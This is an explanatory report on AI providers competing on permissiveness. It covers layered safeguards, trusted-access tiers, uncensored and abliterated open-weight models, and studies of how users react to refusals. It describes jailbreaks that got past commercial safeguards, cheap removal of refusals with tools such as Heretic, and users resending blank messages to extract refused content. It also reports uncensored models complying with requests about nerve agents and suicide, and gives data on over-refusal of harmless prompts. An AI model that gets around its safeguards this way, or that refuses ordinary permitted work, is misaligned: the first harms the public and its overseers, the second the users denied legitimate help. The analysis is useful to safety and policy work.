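# Permissiveness as a selling point among AI model providers

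## What does it mean to compete on permissiveness?

Permissiveness is the range of requests that an AI provider chooses to let its model or product carry out. Most large firms present their limits as part of what makes a powerful product safe to sell, while other sellers advertise the lack of them. Abliteration, a start-up that rents out altered models, invites developers to "build without guardrails" on its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*. xAI has sold its chatbot Grok as less restricted than its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, offer less restricted versions of their models to customers they have vetted.

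The same request can get very different responses from these products. A security engineer who has patched a published software flaw may want to check that the patch works. The surest test is to attack the patched system with a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5, then the company's newest model, answered such a request at different levels of access. The request concerned a critical flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The public version either flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit and instructions for running both. It stopped when asked next to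 run a command on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and gave to a smaller group, also built that attack and tried it on the local test server.

An uncensored model is one built or altered to refuse far fewer requests than the model it derives from. Such a model would very probably write an exploit for anyone with an account. The sample settings in Abliteration's *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, a sales page for security teams, allow exploit generation, and the company reports 3 refusals in 100 harmful test requests. The company's terms require written authorization for any system the customer attacks. But according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company had not yet put robust identity verification in place, so it relies largely on customers to be truthful about having authorization.

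The engineer's message is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. An attacker could send the same message word for word. In explaining its own cybersecurity rules, Anthropic distinguished such cases by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The wording of a request doesn't answer either question, so the large providers have begun to check the customer. These checks also give them a more permissive product to sell. OpenAI's refusal notice advertised that product by linking to its vetting programme.

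### The layers of control

A provider sets permissiveness in several places and can change each one separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, covers all of them.

The usage policy, which sets out in writing what customers may do, comes first. OpenAI allows cybersecurity teaching, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. It forbids developing advanced malware and carrying out chained attacks on other people's live systems. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Exploit development falls in the high-risk class, which Anthropic blocks for the general public even though it says such work is routine for security professionals.

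Written rules affect a model's answers only once they are implemented. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines forbidden requests by itself. The provider can also run safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that flag risky requests or answers. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to identify conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then places the answer in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it ranks too high. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer midway for a second check.

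Instead of refusing a flagged request, a provider can hand it to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an automatic fallback for biology questions put to Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable public model at the time. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and of its coding tool retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Fallbacks make strict flagging easier for customers to accept, because they get a poorer answer instead of none.

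Account checks apply to the user rather than to a single message. OpenAI watches for accounts that repeatedly probe the same prohibited topics, and can block them more strictly or ban them. Account checks can also loosen restrictions through trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic gives the two versions separate names. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, the first for everyone and the second for approved organisations and professionals.

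Removing one layer of safeguards may change little if another remains. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced attack requests with its outer safeguards on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Sol's trained refusals were therefore enough to stop nearly all of those requests without the outer safeguards. The classifiers in those outer safeguards presumably matter more for milder requests, since OpenAI recommends the version without them to most defenders.

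### What open weights take away

Most of these layers work only when the model runs on the provider's own computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download, run and alter. When someone runs it on their own machine, the developer's classifiers, fallbacks and account checks no longer apply. The usage policy remains as a licence, but the developer can hardly enforce it. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but removing it takes little money or time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models on the download site Hugging Face, reports that one team removed most of the protections from a large model for under $200, and that another needed about a hundred examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card. Another method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's internals that produces refusals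 and removes it.

The survey's keyword search found 8,608 repositories, a loose count because "roleplay" was among the search terms. Tests on 20 representative altered models are more informative. These models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones, and smaller models sometimes matched or exceeded much larger ones.

The developer of the original model has little say in any of this. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that Abliteration, a company named after the editing method, launched a model in September 2026 made from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the month before. However, a firm that hosts an altered model for paying customers is itself a provider, with its own servers and accounts, and could restore every layer of safeguards. Abliteration leaves most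 of that to customers, who can write rules for what to block, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

### Refusal threshold and robustness

People often call safeguards "strong" or "weak" without distinguishing between two properties, the refusal threshold and robustness. The refusal threshold is the level of suspected harm at which a system declines, blocks or diverts a request. A strict provider acts on less suspicion than a lax one. Robustness is how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them, usually with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or technique that makes a model do what its provider meant it to refuse. An uncensored model needs no jailbreak, and its alteration is permanent, whereas a provider can often patch a jailbreak. A strict provider may have safeguards that are easy to bypass,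 and a lax provider may reliably block the few things it forbids.

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict threshold** | Claude Fable 5 on cybersecurity: blocks many harmless requests; Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak at its relaunch in July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity: blocks about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models; government testers still broke through in every round |
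| **Lax threshold** | GPT-5.6-Cyber: carries out most advanced attack requests, for customers who pass identity checks | Abliteration's hosted models: few refusals, no robust identity verification |

These placements are rough. Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found several universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. Each unlocked a range of forbidden behaviour. The institute's testers could see the policy wording and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the vulnerabilities they reported, though the institute expected to find more like them. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 rests on different tests, so the top row does not rank the two companies. The lower left cell is the least certain of the four because OpenAI lists identity verification, monitoring and hardware security keys but gives no figures on how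 well these measures stop a determined impostor.

Any threshold for blocking requests will stop some harmless or legitimate ones (false positives, or over-refusals) and let some harmful ones through (false negatives). In OpenAI's biology tests, the model's own refusals of harmless questions fell from 8.3% to 1.1% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These figures exclude the classifiers, which catch much of what the model lets through.

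Threshold and robustness are separate properties, but a firm can gain some robustness by tightening the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then lands within this margin and yields nothing dangerous. The drawback is more false positives. When researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. How serious this drawback is depends on how rare attackers are among the users. Customers do notice it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models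 in August 2026.

A fall in refusals is hard to interpret because the provider may have built a classifier that tells harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or it may have decided to allow more. Anthropic reported that its Fable 5.1 cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Allowing this use is a change of policy, and the 60% figure does not separate its effect from the gain in accuracy.

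### Five areas, five settings

Firms differ mainly over political speech, sexual content, cybersecurity, biology, and military or surveillance use, and these disputes have little in common. With political speech, people disagree about what the harm is, and a refusal can itself look partisan. For sexual content, the main question is who is reading, and OpenAI adds restrictions for ChatGPT users it believes to be under 18. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders want the same answers. Biology has the same problem, but the worst outcome is far worse, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Military and surveillance customers are often governments large enough to negotiate, so the limits that matter may be set by contract and not enforced by a classifier.

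Saying that a company "has become more permissive" means little without saying in which area. The five settings have different buyers and dangers, so a firm has no reason to move them all together, and the engineering does not force it to. Anthropic and OpenAI both run separate access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. With the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI blocked far more in cybersecurity, while its model became more likely to answer harmless biology questions.

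### Two claims about competition

The first claim is that permissive rivals lead mainstream firms to loosen their refusal thresholds. Firms may do this to avoid losing customers, but also because a rival's model can reduce the marginal risk of their own, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and sees a benefit in allowing the rest. It gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have counted as serious then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Under this kind of rule, a capable rival model with few restrictions reduces what is worth blocking, even if no customers leave.

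The other claim is that permissive rivals limit how robust a firm can make its safeguards. If more robust safeguards produce more false positives, and the affected users can switch to a rival, then at some point strengthening the safeguards further will lose the firm more business than it will accept. Gizmodo interpreted Abliteration's launch as an appeal to developers annoyed by refusals, especially Anthropic's. That suggests which customers Abliteration wants, but it isn't evidence of how many have switched.

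Either claim could hold without the other. A firm might leave its usage policy unchanged, including its ban on exploits for the public, but quietly narrow its safety margin to keep customers, which would make its safeguards easier to get around. Another firm might openly allow more and use the effort it saves to strengthen its safeguards against what it still forbids.

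## Who sells uncensored models, and to whom?

Most uncensored models are free downloads published by individuals and small teams. A smaller paid trade has grown around them, consisting of chat services, role-play sites and firms such as Abliteration, which rents altered models to other companies. Since customers can already download a free model that rarely refuses, paid sellers need to offer something more, mostly computing power and privacy. Abliteration also sells tools for restoring some restrictions.

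### Free models and the people who make them

Eric Hartford, a software developer, makes Dolphin, one of the best-known series of uncensored models. He fine-tunes existing open-weight models, which means he trains them further on examples he chooses. Dolphin is free to use, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for computing, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, which also reports that the resulting chatbot would readily tell users how to kill themselves. Nous Research, a start-up, publishes another family of free fine-tuned models called Hermes. It trains them to follow the instructions of whoever runs them, with fewer built-in refusals than mainstream models.

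Philipp Emanuel Weidmann supplies a free program, Heretic, that automates the removal of refusals, so people without training in the field can make their own uncensored models. By April 2026, Heretic had 17,800 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, after a steep rise that began in February. The count comes from *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by the technology chief of Alice, which sells safety testing to AI developers.

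Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap, even when the model is large and capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Developers can't yet prevent it. Researchers quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* built a tool that simulates many kinds of tampering and concluded that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe.

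Some makers openly advertise what their altered models will do. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on an altered GLM-5.3 described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claim they tested it on writing ransomware and on writing keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Another uploader, Audnai, advertises a version that refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

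Hugging Face, the download site, sets the practical limits on the free supply. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account, which users can download after accepting conditions. The label may explain the removal, since the policy is based on what a model is designed to do. But other models marketed for attacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker when he asked why.

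### How large is the supply?

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that count also includes models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories in September 2025, more than either later count, because its search was much broader. It searched names, tags and descriptions for terms that included "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay", and it kept ambiguous cases.

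These figures therefore don't form a series and don't show a fall followed by a recovery. NPR's comparison is the best evidence of growth because it uses one label at two dates, but some of the tenfold rise may reflect a change in how people alter models. Abliteration was new in 2024, and abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

A count of repositories also overstates the number of different models. The most active account in the survey, mradermacher, held 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. Accounts like this convert other people's models into formats that suit home computers, so a single altered model can appear several times. Most of the 1,303 accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams. The top five accounts accounted for 60.6% of the downloads the survey could track, and the top 20 for 85.8%.

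New uncensored models tend to follow good open-weight releases. The survey shows jumps after Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models in 2023, and a slowdown in 2025, which it attributes to a shortage of notable new models to alter. Their makers therefore depend on laboratories that have no part in the work. Those laboratories are increasingly Chinese, with the Qwen family's share of altered models rising from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

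The survey counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models up to 9 September 2025. That is not much more than the 38.4 million that a single ordinary model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. The total for uncensored models leaves out 837 repositories whose download figures were unavailable.

The number of downloads could be much higher or lower than the number of users. Someone who rents a fresh cloud server for each session may download the same model every time. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face would see none of that use. Download counts also don't show what people wanted the model for or whether they ran it. NPR points out that the original developers can't find out either, because these models run on the user's own machine and don't need the internet.

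The survey treated hosted use as too rare to distort its results much. On 3 October 2025, OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models through one connection, offered one uncensored model among 529. The assumption looks weaker a year later. AllModels advertises its *Abliterated Model Router* as "One endpoint for every abliterated model". The router sends each request to one of several competing hosts and lists token prices for comparison. It carries altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Sellers of hosted uncensored models now compete on price, and download counts don't include their customers.

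### Chat services and role-play sites

Companies offer lightly restricted models through an ordinary chat window for the many people who would rather not install a model themselves. Venice.ai, a well-known example, advertises its service as both private and uncensored. The two features appeal to the same customers, because people who ask questions that a mainstream chatbot would refuse often don't want those questions on file. Any hosted service is technically able to read the questions, so its users have to rely on the company's promise of privacy, which they wouldn't need with a model on their own computer.

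Role-play sites sell conversations with invented characters, many of them romantic or sexual. A refusal breaks the story the customer came for, so these sites have reason to want permissive models, whether or not they use the word "uncensored". They don't necessarily need fully uncensored ones, because a model can play a pirate well and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

The evidence on how people use uncensored models is mostly anecdotal and doesn't show how common each use is. NPR found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI got a recommendation for Heretic. Some uses are respectable. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counter-terrorism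 research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

### Abliteration

Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025, targets companies. When the service went live, Abliteration.ai wrote in *Built a less‑filtered LLM chat & API* that the goal was to "stop refusing every borderline or research prompt, but still block clearly harmful stuff". But by late summer 2026, the company's website advertised AI that "doesn't say no".

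The model that drew wide attention, Abliteration's abliterated-model-large-v2, came out on 31 August 2026. It is an altered version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had presented on 14 August without releasing the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first. It released the weights on 28 August, only three days before Abliteration was selling access to its version, so the hardening can't have been much of an obstacle. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past even the unaltered model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests.

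Other people's altered versions of GLM-5.3 are available as downloads, so Abliteration is mainly selling the hosting. KIberblick lists the model's minimum hardware requirement as 217 GB, which rules out nearly all home computers. Abliteration runs the model on its own servers and does not release its altered weights. Developers can switch to the service with very little work because it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One of the company's sales pages, *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, reads: "When your LLM provider refuses valid work, switch the model endpoint."

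*Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the version of Abliteration's home page that announces the GLM-5.3 model, lists the intended customers: red teams (who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), content-moderation teams, machine-learning researchers, producers of training data, and defence and government contractors. The page's code also contains keywords for search engines, including "openai refused prompt alternative" and "claude refused prompt alternative". Abliteration evidently hopes to attract people whose prompts a large provider has just refused.

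Some of these customers need harmful text to build safeguards. A firm training a filter to recognise harassment wants thousands of examples of it, and a mainstream model may decline to write them. Abliteration also reports strong early demand for testing AI agents like those banks deploy, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The tester uses the uncensored model to try to make the agent do something it isn't authorised to do. This is the company's own account of its customers, and it has an incentive to emphasise respectable uses such as testing bank agents.

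Abliteration sells the Policy Gateway to businesses that want limits. The gateway applies the customer's rules to each request, which it can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or pass to a person. In the examples on the home page, it refuses a request for help harassing a coworker, while a security team gets a demonstration exploit for a known flaw. Abliteration advertises this as "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The controls protect a well-meaning company from misuse by its own users and employees, but a customer with bad intentions can leave them off.

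Abliteration bans text describing child sexual abuse material and self-harm but imposes few other limits that apply to all customers. Its models also can't generate images or video. The self-harm ban makes the service stricter on suicide than the Dolphin chatbot that 404 Media described. The company says it chose not to use standard identity checks because it considers them poor at separating legitimate use from abuse, and it warns that access barriers could shut out smaller providers. It also doesn't store prompts or answers from ordinary use of the model, only operational data. Security teams have good reason to want this, since their prompts may describe unfixed flaws. But without a record of prompts, Abliteration can hardly watch for accounts that keep probing dangerous topics, as OpenAI does, and investigators may have little evidence after an attack.

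Criticism came within days. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen called the model a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling what are in effect jailbroken versions of other firms' models, Gizmodo reported. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". No federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the Trump administration's voluntary pre-release checks exempted open-source models. Neither critic pointed to an attack carried out with the model in the remarks Gizmodo quoted. Amahadeen's prediction looks reasonably accurate, because AllModels now lists several hosts for the same altered models.

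On 23 October Abliteration added a cheaper model, Abliterated Large Flash, made from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The company recommended it to "product owners and defenders". Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, found the timing terrible. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and developers were still rushing to install the fixes. Both defenders and attackers had an urgent use for a permissive model, and the lower price and lack of identity checks made this one easier for them to get.

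### The dispute over removing refusals

Hartford has argued that an uncensored model contains nothing new, because the information is already in the base model, which is the model before a developer trains it to behave as an assistant. He is right that removing refusals doesn't teach a model any chemistry, but it does change what a person without technical skill can get out of it. Orr's company used Heretic on models from six families and gave each model 110 dangerous requests, on subjects from nerve agents to phishing. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests, and one had refused every request before the change. Compliance is a limited measure, since a model may comply by giving instructions that don't work.

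Sources disagree about how well altered models work. Abliteration says its editing leaves the original model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes the process as uncertain for the largest models and often damaging to them. If the article is right, the most capable uncensored models are somewhat less dangerous than their benchmark scores suggest, and a worse purchase for the security teams that Abliteration wants as customers.

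Weidmann compares AI to a search engine. He told NPR that criminals use models as they use other tools, and he told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Hunter's experience with abliterated models counts against the comparison, because some of them respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, which a search engine doesn't do. That tone troubles him more than the information does, and he worries about its effect on an isolated person with nobody else to talk to.

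Weidmann also told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever". OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes lend this some support, since the company decides who counts as a legitimate user. So does an incident in July 2026, when Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help it fight off an attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). But GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open-weight model, so the incident is stronger support for having open models that defenders can run themselves than for removing whatever refusals they have.

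The security researchers mostly accept that skilled attackers could remove the refusals on their own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes this from giving finished models to everyone. On this view, sellers and download sites add risk by saving people effort, and most of the added risk comes from people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves. That added risk shrinks as tools like Heretic make the removal easier. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish the science behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about the practice.

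Abliterated models and the tools for making them are openly available on Hugging Face and GitHub, although Representative Andy Ogles spoke of a "black market" after NCITE demonstrated such models to members of Congress in April 2026. Because a few accounts serve most of the downloads, a platform could make uncensored models much harder to find by removing a few dozen accounts, but it could not recall the copies that people already have. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available to the public if Hugging Face takes abliterated models down.

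## Do users choose models that refuse less?

People strongly prefer an answer to a refusal when they see the two side by side. It is much less clear whether refusals make them switch providers. Researchers have measured votes, ratings and abandoned conversations, but usually only the companies know how many customers cancel and why.

### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena, gives a user's prompt to two models and asks the user which answer is better. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch classed a refusal as ethical if it cited legal, moral or safety grounds, and as technical if it cited something the model can't do, such as looking up the current gold price. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand to train and test a classifier, which then sorted the full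 set. The classifier chose the right category for 88% of the test responses.

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, lost 33% and otherwise tied. Technical refusals won 16% of the time and ethical refusals 8%. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time. Some models that refuse more may also be worse in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for answer length. Ethical refusals still cut the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for technical ones.

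Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgement of their motives. It may also matter that a technical refusal is sometimes the best answer available. If a model has no access to today's gold price, a response that says so should beat one that makes up a figure.

Users penalize models much less for raising a concern and then doing the task than for refusing. Answers with an ethical warning won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

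About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged prompts. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity did better, at 15%, but still lost more than twice as often as they won. More accurate safeguards would remove many of the refusals that users dislike, but users would still dislike most of the rest. This is partly because the voter also wrote the prompt, and someone who wants illegal advice will vote for the model that gives it, even if most people would rather it didn't.

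*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect market shares. It found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares but also refused more, which gave lower-quality open models a chance to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary models could gain more share. This fits the trade in uncensored models, whose buyers may accept a somewhat worse model if it will do what they ask. But these votes are a weak basis for estimating market shares, because voters compare two free answers and don't have to pay for either model or move any work to it.

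### Full refusals and partial answers

Refusals also vary in how much help they offer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot responses on seven-point scales. Each participant rated four full answers and four different kinds of refusal, for a total of 3,840 sets of ratings. The researchers gave each question a harmless or malicious motive. For example, a person asking how vaccines work might be a medical student or someone writing a speech against vaccination.

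The kinds of refusal ranged from a bare "I can't answer that" to a partial answer, which gave general information but no usable detail. These are the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression:

| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the chatbot | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
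| Refusal with an offer of related help | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

A bare refusal lowered participants' willingness to keep using the chatbot by about three points, while a partial answer lowered it by only 1.2. The motive participants were assigned made almost no difference overall. Those assigned a malicious motive also liked full answers, and they reacted worse to most kinds of refusal than those assigned a harmless one.

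The result gives some support to fallbacks. But the partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, and participants rated them before they could try to use them. A programmer who needs working code would soon notice the gap, and might be angrier about a hidden refusal than an open one.

Participants also asked mild questions about classic jokes, balanced diets and travel rules, so nearly every refusal would have looked excessive to someone who didn't know the assigned motive. Zheng and colleagues could not check how far people stayed in their malicious roles. Participants only predicted whether they would use the chatbot again, and they had no rival product to choose instead.

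### Abandoned conversations

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring lost business by checking whether people continued a conversation after a refusal. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same model may refuse one user's prompt and answer a nearly identical prompt from someone else, which Kireyev treated as a natural experiment. The data covered 15 models and came from two public collections of chat logs. Kireyev kept only prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, since most refusals occur there, and then checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

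Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, which gave 19 combinations of model and users. Thirteen had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, but some could still have had one. The data for GPT-4.1-mini rule out a drop of more than about one point, while the data for GPT-4o-mini, in a sample with extra risky prompts, are compatible with either a drop of 11 points or a small gain.

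The original GPT-4 of March 2023 lost the most when it refused, 17.4 points. The loss fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. The loss also depended on who was using the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in a sample of general traffic, but only 2.9 in the sample with extra risky prompts.

Companies that look only at their own logs could easily overestimate these losses. A simple comparison for one older open model, Koala-13b, suggested a 21-point loss from refusals. After Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked, the estimate fell to 3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies, so the simple comparison counts departures that would have happened anyway as losses from refusals. A firm that made this mistake might loosen its safeguards to win back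 users who hadn't left because of refusals.

Some people also continue a conversation because the model refused. In the sample with additional risky prompts, 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo users' follow-ups to a refusal were blank messages, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the written follow-ups, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev counts all of this as continued engagement, but much of it comes from people trying to get past the safeguards.

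These logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against assuming the effects would be the same size in consumer products. The study also covers single conversations rather than accounts, so it is unclear whether users who stop after a refusal switch providers for good or return later.

### Role-play on OpenRouter

OpenRouter can see which models people pick when they have hundreds to choose from, which votes and chat logs don't show. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of over 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The team came from OpenRouter and from Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Dolphin.

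Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and programming for 15% to 20%. On Chinese open models, the role-play share was lower, at about 33%. Proprietary models' share of all role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year.

Aubakirova and colleagues think that lighter content filters are part of open models' appeal. That is plausible, but they couldn't confirm it because they had no access to prompts or answers and so couldn't count refusals. Open models are also often cheaper and easier to adapt to a particular character. The "role-play" category is broad, ranging from fantasy games to anything the classifier labelled as adult content.

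OpenRouter's customers are people and companies that want to choose among many models, often developers and hobbyists, so they are not typical users. The data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and everyone who runs a model on their own computer. The categories come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The study also counts tokens rather than people, so a few busy role-play apps could account for much of the total.

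Even on OpenRouter, most traffic went to proprietary models. Open models had reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so role-play on them made up roughly a sixth of the total. Programming grew much faster, from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of programming spending for most of that period, so developers were evidently willing to pay for a restricted model that wrote good code.

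### AI Dungeon and Replika

Twice in the early 2020s, a popular product suddenly became much stricter, and its users could leave. Both products depended on the kind of fiction that filters often block.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player goes along. Its maker, Latitude, launched it in late 2019, and it had over a million players six weeks later. In early 2021 Latitude learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then its only supplier of models, changed its content policy to ban such material. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and using OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence.

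Latitude built its own filter, and it worked badly. It flagged innocent stories, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. Others were banned for text the model had written because its training data contained unsafe material. Staff also read players' private stories to check them. VICE's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* reported that Latitude had begun testing the filter without telling players. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6 after the April 2021 update, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*.

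Some players moved to NovelAI, a rival story-writing service that started that year, or to KoboldAI, a free program they could run on their own machines. But AI Dungeon gives no figure for how many left, and players who gave it a low rating may have kept playing. Many also objected to strangers reading their stories, which a more permissive filter with the same human checks would not have fixed.

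Latitude ended the manual checks in August 2021. It also agreed on a fallback with OpenAI. Techdirt reported that a prompt that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models so the player could continue. Latitude later changed its main supplier and stopped relying on a single one. This departure by a business customer is the best documented in the affair.

Replika, an AI companion app, tightened its rules in February 2023. Early that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data or face a fine of up to €20 million. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, users found that their companions no longer responded to sexual advances. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who considered himself married to his companion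 and found her suddenly rejecting him.

Some paying users reported getting refunds, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, but those reports don't show how many people left. The best research on the episode is about users' feelings. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that users felt their companion no longer had the same identity. People are unlikely to feel that way when a general-purpose assistant refuses a request, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude.

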